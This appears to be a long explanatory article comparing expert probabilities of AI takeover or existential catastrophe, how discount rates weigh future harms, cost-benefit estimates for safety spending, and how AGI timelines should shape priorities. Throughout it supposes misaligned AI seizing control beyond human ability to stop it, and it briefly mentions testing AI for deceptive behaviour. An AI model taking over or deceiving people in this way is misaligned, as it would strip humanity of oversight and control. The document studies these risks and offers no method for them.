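| Ord: 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | Allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk | 2020 |
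| Carlsmith: more than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | None; includes the chance that nobody builds such AI | May 2022 |
| Christiano: 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future, with or without mass death | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | Allows for efforts at prevention | 2023 |
| Hinton: 10–20% | A catastrophe caused by AI, not defined further | Thirty years | Not stated | About the end of 2024 |
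| Christiano: about 10% | AI takeover | One year | Allows for some precautions that slow development | November 2026 |
| Christiano: about 50% | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | November 2026 |

Ord's, Carlsmith's and Hinton's estimates can be roughly converted to a common horizon of 2070. Ord's 10% runs to 2120, as Hadshar points out, though people often quote it as a figure for this century. At a constant hazard rate it comes to about 5% by 2070, and it could be as high as 10% if all the danger comes before then. Carlsmith's estimate is already for 2070. Hinton's thirty years end in about 2054, so his figure for 2070 must be at least 10%, and a constant hazard rate would put it between 15% and 29%. The three estimates are closer together than a reader might guess, but the comparison assumes that Hinton meant something as bad as an existential catastrophe.

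Hinton's figure comes from the newsletter article *What Are the Odds?* (2026), which presents it as a downward revision from the roughly 50% he gave on leaving Google in 2023. The article describes the earlier figure as the chance of AI "taking over", with no end date, and the later one as the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years. Someone could hold both views at once, so the two figures alone don't show that Hinton became more optimistic.

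Christiano's 46% can't be converted to a fixed date without a forecast of when AI will make human labour obsolete. If a reader gives that a 60% chance by 2060, the risk by 2070 from AI built by 2060 is 60% × 46%, or about 28%, but this figure depends as much on the reader's forecast as on Christiano's. The 46% also combines several outcomes, with 22 points for AI takeover, 9 for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other irreversible mistakes made while technology was changing quickly. He put the chance that most people would die within the same ten years at 20%. Comparing an estimate of extinction with his 46% instead of this 20% would more than double the apparent disagreement.

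### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

The estimates in the last two rows of the table are for the same outcome and were made in the same month, but they have different conditions. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said there was a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would lower it by slowing development. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

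Christiano's 10% estimate for one year allows for some precautions, but his 50% estimate for three years does not, so the 40-point difference is not his estimate of the risk in the second and third years. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) makes clear that only the longer-term figure depends on companies failing to act. Christiano gave no three-year estimate that allows for precautions. It would have to be at least 10%, because it includes the first year, and would presumably be below 50%.

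He also told the audience that for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The implied period is the rest of each listener's life, so it is longer for a student than for a pensioner. The remark doesn't mean the chance is above 50%, since the most likely of many causes can still be fairly unlikely. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", turns it into a much stronger claim.

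Christiano's overall estimate of the chance of takeover has probably risen since 2023, so the change in his figures doesn't just reflect the same risk arriving sooner. In 2023 he put the chance at 22% with no end date. In 2026 he gave about 10% for a single year, and said in the lecture that much of the three-year risk comes later than that. If the second and third years together add as much risk as the first, the three-year total is about 20%, and the 2023 estimate would leave only about 2 percentage points for all later years.

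Christiano's conditional estimates point the same way. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that AI built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it. His 2026 figure is also about 50%, but it covers only three years and assumes fast development, which is probably a milder condition than no effort at prevention. The change may still be smaller than it looks. He warned in 2023 that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so differences of less than a factor of two mean little.

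Christiano's one-year figure does conflict with other experts' views, by the test at the start of this section. In 2023 he thought most people would die in about half of takeovers. If he still thinks so, his 10% chance of a takeover by November 2027 implies about a 5% chance of one that kills most people. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. That probability is lower despite the longer horizon and less extreme outcome. Part of the gap may be due to new information, since Christiano said that developments over the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming. Another part may be due to delay, if the deaths would come years after the takeover. Unless these explain nearly all of the gap, he and the median expert disagree about how dangerous AI is.

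## Deciding how much later harms count

Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe in every future year can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because they give different weight to later harms. An analyst chooses both when the analysis stops and how much weight to give later years before that point, and people often confuse these two choices.

A study that ends in 2100 and weighs every year equally counts a death in 2099 the same as a death tomorrow, but ignores a death in 2101. A study with no end date and a 3% annual discount rate counts the death in 2101 at about 11% of the weight of a death today. The discount rate is a judgement about how much later harms matter. People usually stop at 2100 because they can't forecast any further, which doesn't show that later harms matter less.

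The discount rate also determines how much a cut-off leaves out. At 3%, 11% of the weight of all future years falls after 2100. At 0.1% the share is 93%, so an analyst who chose that rate and then stopped at 2100 would discard most of what the rate was meant to include.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists often build the discount rate, *r*, from a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

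*r* = *δ* + *μg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, which lowers the weight of a benefit simply because it comes later. The term *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the British Treasury, lists the values behind the UK's long-standing 3.5% discount rate as 0.5% for *δ*, 1 for *μ* and 2% for *g*. These give 2.5%, and the Treasury adds 1% for catastrophic and other broad risks.

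The growth term applies to money, not directly to lives. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, so an extra £100 will matter much less to them, but dying will not. For this reason the UK has discounted health benefits at only 1.5%, leaving out the growth term. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money at a value that rises by about 2% a year and then apply the ordinary rate, which gives nearly the same result. An analyst who applies 3% to deaths but forgets to raise the value of a life over time gives a death in 100 years 5% of the weight of a death today. Raising that value by 2% a year would bring the weight to 38%.

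### Deaths soon and the lost future

At a constant discount rate *r*, a harm *t* years from now has 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the weight of the same harm today. The weights of all future years add up to 1/*r*.

| Discount rate | Weight of a harm in 10 years | Weight of a harm in 100 years | Total weight of all future years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1,000 years |
| 1.5% | 86% | 23% | 67 years |
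| 3% | 74% | 5% | 33 years |
| 7% | 51% | 0.1% | 14 years |

The discount rate has little effect on the weight of deaths expected soon, but it largely determines how much the lost future adds. Suppose AI would kill everyone ten years from now. Raising the annual discount rate from 0.1% to 3% lowers the weight of those deaths from 99% to 74% of what it would be today, which would rarely change a decision. But extinction also removes every later year of human life, and the total weight of those years falls by a factor of 40, from the equivalent of 990 present years to 25.

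Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it also prevents all future lives. How much worse it is depends almost entirely on how much those lives count. Suppose that after the first war the population stays at 1% of its old size for 300 years and then recovers fully. At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, extinction is nearly four times as bad. At 3%, it is only about 1% worse, because the years after the recovery have almost no weight.

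### Whether later people should count for less

Most of the philosophical dispute is over pure time preference. Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Parfit argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths about 700 years from now, which is hard to justify to the people who will be alive then. The economist Nicholas Stern took a similar view in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set *δ* at 0.1% a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive.

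William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the discount rate should match the returns people earn in markets. If a government can earn 4% elsewhere, a project that returns 1% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. This is a good argument about a dam or a railway, but it is much weaker for extinction, because an investment fund can't compensate people who are dead or were never born. But Nordhaus's side can point out that a rate near zero would require people today to make large sacrifices for successors who will probably be richer.

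The two approaches currently give similar risk-free rates for Britain. Freeman and Groom's updated Ramsey formula gives about 1.9%, and inflation-linked government bonds yield about 2%.

Stern's allowance for extinction, 0.1% a year, is itself a risk estimate, and it implies an almost 10% chance of extinction per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the total weight of the future is 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should average the totals, not the rates. The average, 5,500 years, corresponds to a constant rate of 0.018% a year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

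An analyst who already estimates the probability of catastrophe year by year should leave it out of the discount rate, or the same risk will count twice. Bostrom excludes ordinary mortality from his discount rate for this reason. An analyst could easily make this mistake with the UK's extra 1%. If that were a yearly chance of extinction, the risk over a century would be 63%. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but justify it instead on the grounds that most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

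### What a safer century is worth if the danger never falls

Even without pure time preference, extinction risk limits how much the future can be worth. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same extinction risk, *r* (now a risk per century, not a discount rate). A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

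*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later centuries as they were.

1. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and a future beyond it worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
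3. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity will not last as long afterwards. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it completely is worth only one century.

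If a project cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher estimate of the risk lowers the project's value. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 5 years, compared with 50 years for taking one point off a 2% risk.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, so that even a minute reduction outweighs almost anything else. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years of life, so a 10% cut in the risk is worth 80 billion years, a huge benefit by ordinary standards. But a cut of one part in a trillion is worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

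More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect while the risk stays high. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950 if it is 0.2%. With constant value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk by 10% in *every* future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

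### Whether the danger will pass

People who think the risk is high usually reply that it will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad extends the model to include such a period. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century and then falls. The values for one dangerous century are calculated from his formula, and the others are from the paper.

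| Risk per century after the danger passes | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

The value of reducing risk now is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying over one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

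He doubts all three of the reasons he considers for expecting such a fall.

- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by as much as the argument needs. China and India, for example, each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government of the whole world would represent less than seven times as many people as either of theirs does now.
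- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model has richer societies spending more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.
- **Space settlement.** Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only one in 10,000. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

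In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the most important case for AI risk, the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent later ones from doing harm, which would mean a time of perils lasting one century. In that case, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction rises in proportion to the risk, so pessimism about AI strengthens the case for reducing that risk. If people can go on misusing AI in every century, Thorstad's original result is closer to the truth.

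Uncertainty between these views favours those who expect the danger to pass. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and otherwise expects a constant 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Thorstad's arguments show that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support, but even a low probability that it is true considerably raises the value of reducing risk now.

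### Counting only people alive now

The case for preventing a catastrophe doesn't have to depend on the distant future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the cost-benefit methods the US government already uses for road safety and pollution. These methods rely on the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a large group of people would together pay to remove small risks that would otherwise be expected to kill one of them.

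Shulman and Thornley count events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of 17%. At a constant hazard rate, that is 1.85% over ten years. Since some people would survive, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

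They then assess a package of measures that includes vaccine research, arms control and AI safety research.

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. That saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
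4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

The package passes even at 7%, the steepest discount rate that US agencies use. At 3%, the benefit would be about $945 billion. The result depends much more on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk than on the discount rate. Shulman and Thornley support that assumption mainly by judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the package fails at the 7% rate.

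Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance. At the same values, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. This seems a modest requirement, though spreading Ord's AI risk evenly over a century may overstate or understate the risk in this decade.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their argument. They object that an argument based on an overwhelming loss of future lives would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They argue that voters would reject such policies but would accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

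Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income would be worth spending on AI risk alone. He reasons that because US agencies value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

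In the main version of his model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model discounts at 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

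| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Moving the danger from ten years away to twenty lowers the share to spend each year, mostly because society can spread the spending over more years. Adding one future generation, the most Jones includes, nearly doubles the share. But the case for spending a large amount doesn't depend on counting that generation.

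The exact percentages deserve little trust, because nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Optimal spending is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the main version's other assumptions are unchanged. Counting only present lives can therefore justify very large spending on AI safety, but only for someone who thinks that the near-term risk is well above 0.1% and that spending can usefully reduce it.

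### How present lives can also favour speed

People alive today will die without any help from AI, so a horizon limited to their lives also gives reasons not to wait. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when:

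(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Discounting each year of life at 3%, with the original death rates, would lower it nearly as much, to about 44%.

Launching now and never launching are rarely the only options, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of his results.

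| Risk if launched today, and how fast it falls | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, with life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | No wait | 29 years | No wait |
| 50%, not falling | No wait | Never launch | No wait |

Discounting the future favours waiting in the simple model because most of the gain from launching is centuries of extra life far in the future, while the risk of dying comes soon, at launch. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, waiting postpones that improvement, so discounting can favour an earlier launch.

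The model probably overstates the harm of short delays because it simplifies everyone's chance of dying to a constant 2.5% a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but over the next few years, about a third as many people would die during a delay as in the model.

In the more detailed versions of Bostrom's analysis, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. He also notes that the old and the seriously ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

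He says that the paper leaves out future generations and doesn't identify the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads it as mostly favouring rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal because, if humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay gives up only 0.001% of that future and is worth accepting for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. But this assumes almost no discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same delay gives up about a quarter of the future's total weight, and the case for patience is much weaker.

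Jones and Bostrom reach compatible conclusions from the same horizon. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safe, while Bostrom asks when to launch it. Someone who cares only about people alive today could consistently support both very high safety spending and a fairly short wait before launch.

### The rates governments use now

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The 2003 version set discount rates of 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2%, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the revision's default rates for long-term effects fell gradually to 1.1% by 2164. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, so the official rates are again 3% and 7%.

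Experts disagree about whether this was a loss. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes wide support for the 2% rate among economists and philosophers. But in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, one of the official peer reviewers recalls that most reviewers thought the new approach to discounting was unwise.

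The UK Treasury has announced a cut in its discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, WDEZ reported, and promised details in the budget of 28 October 2026. The change follows Freeman and Groom's review, which also recommends a lower rate for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. These projects help most when people are worst off, so valuing them by the average forecast understates their benefits.

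| Official or recommended rate | Weight of a harm in 10 years | Weight of a harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, lower rate: 3% | 74% | 5% |
| US, higher rate: 7% | 51% | 0.1% |
| UK review, standard projects: 3%, falling to 2.25% | 74% | 8% |
| UK review, disaster protection: 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 86% | 34% |

Work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to fit the reviewers' description of disaster protection, though they don't mention such work. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate. That rate would make little difference to the weight of a catastrophe expected within ten years, but would more than quadruple the weight of one a century away.

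Freeman and Groom recommend no standard discount rate for effects more than 125 years away, because over such long periods small changes in the assumptions change the result enormously. They want a separate analysis of how projects with such distant effects would affect people's welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they also ask officials to show the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI risk assessment could likewise list undiscounted expected deaths before 2035, from 2035 to 2100, and after 2100.

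## Setting priorities when the arrival date is uncertain

To decide which danger to work on first, an official needs to estimate what work done today would achieve as well as when the harm will come, so a list of expected harms by period is not enough. Starting with the soonest danger is a mistake if a later one takes longer to prepare for. A catastrophe expected in eight years needs attention now if the defences take seven years to build, while one expected in two years can wait if the remedy takes a month.

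### Where AI ranks among global risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. It also ranks them 8th for 2026 alone. It makes little sense for AI to seem a leading danger this year but a minor one over two years, since the two years include 2026.

This is because the Forum asked different questions. For 2026, 1,302 respondents each picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale", and the Forum counted the picks. For two and ten years, 1,105 respondents scored the likely severity of the risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A risk that greatly worries a few people can rank high in a count of first choices but low in an average.

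| Risk | Rank for 2026 (share of picks) | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Armed conflict involving states | 2nd (14%) | 5th | 12th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs | 1st (18%) | 1st | 19th |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st (1%) | 26th | 2nd |

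AI's 8th place also rests on few people. Its 4% share is about 52 respondents, and the risk in 17th place had about 26.

Comparing the two-year and ten-year ranks can mislead, even though both come from the same question, because a risk's rank also depends on how the other risks score. Armed conflict falls seven places between the two horizons, although respondents expected only geoeconomic confrontation to become less severe. AI climbs more places than biodiversity loss (25 versus 24), but the World Economic Forum reports that biodiversity loss had the sharpest rise in severity. All 33 average scores on the Forum's chart fall within about three points of the scale, so the typical gap between neighbouring risks is less than a tenth of a point, and a small change in score can move a risk several places.

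The categories also overlap. The Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they saw its dangers as distant, or because they counted them under other risks such as misinformation. A company that leaves AI off its two-year list may still be dealing with it under "misinformation" (2nd) or "cyber insecurity" (6th). The AI category also covers effects on jobs and society, so its 5th place over ten years doesn't measure concern about extinction.

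AI's 5th place in the ten-year ranking also doesn't show when in the decade respondents expect the harm. Someone who fears a crisis in 2029 and someone who fears one in 2035 could give the same ten-year score. Two-year ranks can also change fast. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 9th to 1st in a single year. The respondents answered in August and September 2025, so AI's 30th place in the two-year ranking is already old evidence for anyone planning for 2028.

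### What AI safety leaders would fund

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked more directly about the division of effort. Its 59 respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work. Their median estimates were a 25% risk of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 and a 2033 arrival date for AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

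Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On misaligned AI, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

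The expected date may drive the priority, but part of the split could come from a disagreement about danger, since respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to think the risk was higher (the correlation was weak, at −0.25). The question was also ambiguous. One commenter guessed that some people had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and voted for less of something to allow more of the rest.

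The same commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos promoting work on human takeover, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety, so a group of AI safety people will tend to expect it early.

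These criticisms apply most strongly to the medians, which are poor evidence of what experts in general believe. They affect the split less because it compares people within the same group, but that group has only 59 people, divided in two.

### The case for planning around an early arrival

Others can make up for much of what people neglect today if AGI arrives in 2045, but a 2028 arrival would leave no time to notice a neglected problem and train people to solve it.

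Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made a modest version of this argument in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). His median estimate for when an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027. He thought that people with later medians should still give this scenario at least about a 10% chance, which is enough to require a detailed plan. He argued that the plan should work even with no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties, and a company that refuses to delay by more than three months. This is a good argument for having such a plan, but it doesn't show that most of the money and people should go to the early scenario.

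Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives reasons for going further. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had the chance to contribute, so each matters more. Planners can also predict more reliably which companies, methods and politicians will be involved. It is easier to switch from short-term to long-term plans than the reverse, although some long-term work, such as building a community of researchers, can't be rushed at the end.

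He adds that for people who think the overall risk is low, much of it may lie in unusually early arrivals. The forecaster described earlier, for example, sees a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 70% chance that it arrives later, and puts the danger at 40% in the first case and 13% in the second. Early arrival therefore contributes 10 percentage points of risk and late arrival about 9. Early arrival accounts for just over half of her total risk, even though it makes up only about a quarter of the probability that AGI arrives at all.

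However, effort may achieve little even when the risk is high. Extra work probably helps most when the outcome could go either way, so someone who thinks early AGI almost certainly ends in disaster may do more good by preparing for later arrival, when success is still possible. Delaney lists this among the reasons to plan for later dates, but finds the case for early ones somewhat stronger. He tentatively suggests planning around the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving.

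Plans can also become obsolete for reasons other than a changed forecast. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) argued that many AI governance strategies were obsolete because of shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and new Chinese competition. The last two would have given a funder reason to reconsider its plans even if its forecast had stayed the same.

### Whether the 10% date should be the deadline

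In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn (2022) argued for an even earlier planning date. He said that because the whole world is at stake, forecasters should lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and people should treat that year as the deadline for solving alignment. He considered planning around a median date decades away a gamble with everyone's lives. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw a 10% chance that aliens would land within 10 to 15 years, humanity would do far more to prepare than it is doing for AGI.

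In January 2026, Colbourn (2026) put the 10% date at that same year in *AI Risk timelines*. He also changed what people had to finish by the deadline. He saw no prospect of solving alignment that year, so he called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

Commenters questioned what the 10% measured. The figure combined public forecasts, including a Metaculus question about "weak" AGI. To count as weak AGI, a system had to pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn a video game. One commenter argued that a system could do all this without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system with all these abilities would be general enough to do AI research and improve itself. The commenter pointed out that a company could train one system on just those tasks. Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody seemed to be doing so.

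The date also doesn't account for how dangerous AGI would be. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by that date, someone who thinks it brings a 5% chance of catastrophe would put the risk from systems that arrive by then at only 0.5%. Colbourn acknowledged in 2022 that the probability of catastrophe matters, and proposed asking forecasters for both.

The choice of 10% is fairly arbitrary. In 2022 he supported his claim of a growing consensus with an estimate of more than 10% within 14 years. When a reader objected, he conceded that this might mean 6 or 7% within ten years, but said the difference would hardly change what he did. If so, it isn't clear why 10% should set the deadline.

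It is better to set a deadline by comparing the loss from being late with the loss from hurrying. Suppose being unprepared when AGI arrives would mean a loss of 100 units, and each extra year allowed for preparation saves 4 units because people can work more cheaply and carefully. Taking another year is worthwhile only if AGI has less than a 4% chance of arriving in that year. If being unprepared would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the limit is 0.04%, and people should finish as soon as they can. Colbourn is therefore right that the median is a poor deadline when the stakes are extreme, but the right percentage depends on the task.

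Publicising a date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving also has a drawback. If the forecast is sound, the date will pass without AGI nine times out of ten, and many people will conclude that those who gave the warning were wrong.

### The case for also planning for a late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, which researches how to manage the arrival of advanced AI, Toby Ord says he thinks that naming a year misleads people and that planners should use the whole range of plausible dates. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after he wrote the essay. When Wiblin interviewed him that August for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), his median was still 2038, but he could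 not rule out arrival within nine months.

Even people known for early forecasts spread their probability widely. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two-thirds of cases.

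Ord warns governments against picking whichever plausible arrival date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes that it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, when it will probably be too late for anything but crude measures. He wants governments and society to prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it rather than only hedging against it.

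Ord argues that slow projects lose less value than people assume. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or training students can take longer, but the benefits may compound.

The 80% figure is right only if the whole benefit arrives in year five. If a book's influence builds up evenly from 2031 to 2038, while the chance that AI has already arrived rises from 20% to 50%, the book keeps only about 65% of its value. Ord also accepts that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about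 half the time after accounting for both effects.

Later arrival also makes plans tailored to the present less useful. By 2035 different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may have strong views about AI. Ord therefore advises against compromising too much to please the people in charge today.

### How much good effort does at each date

The two sides disagree about both probabilities and *leverage*, meaning how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at a given time. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

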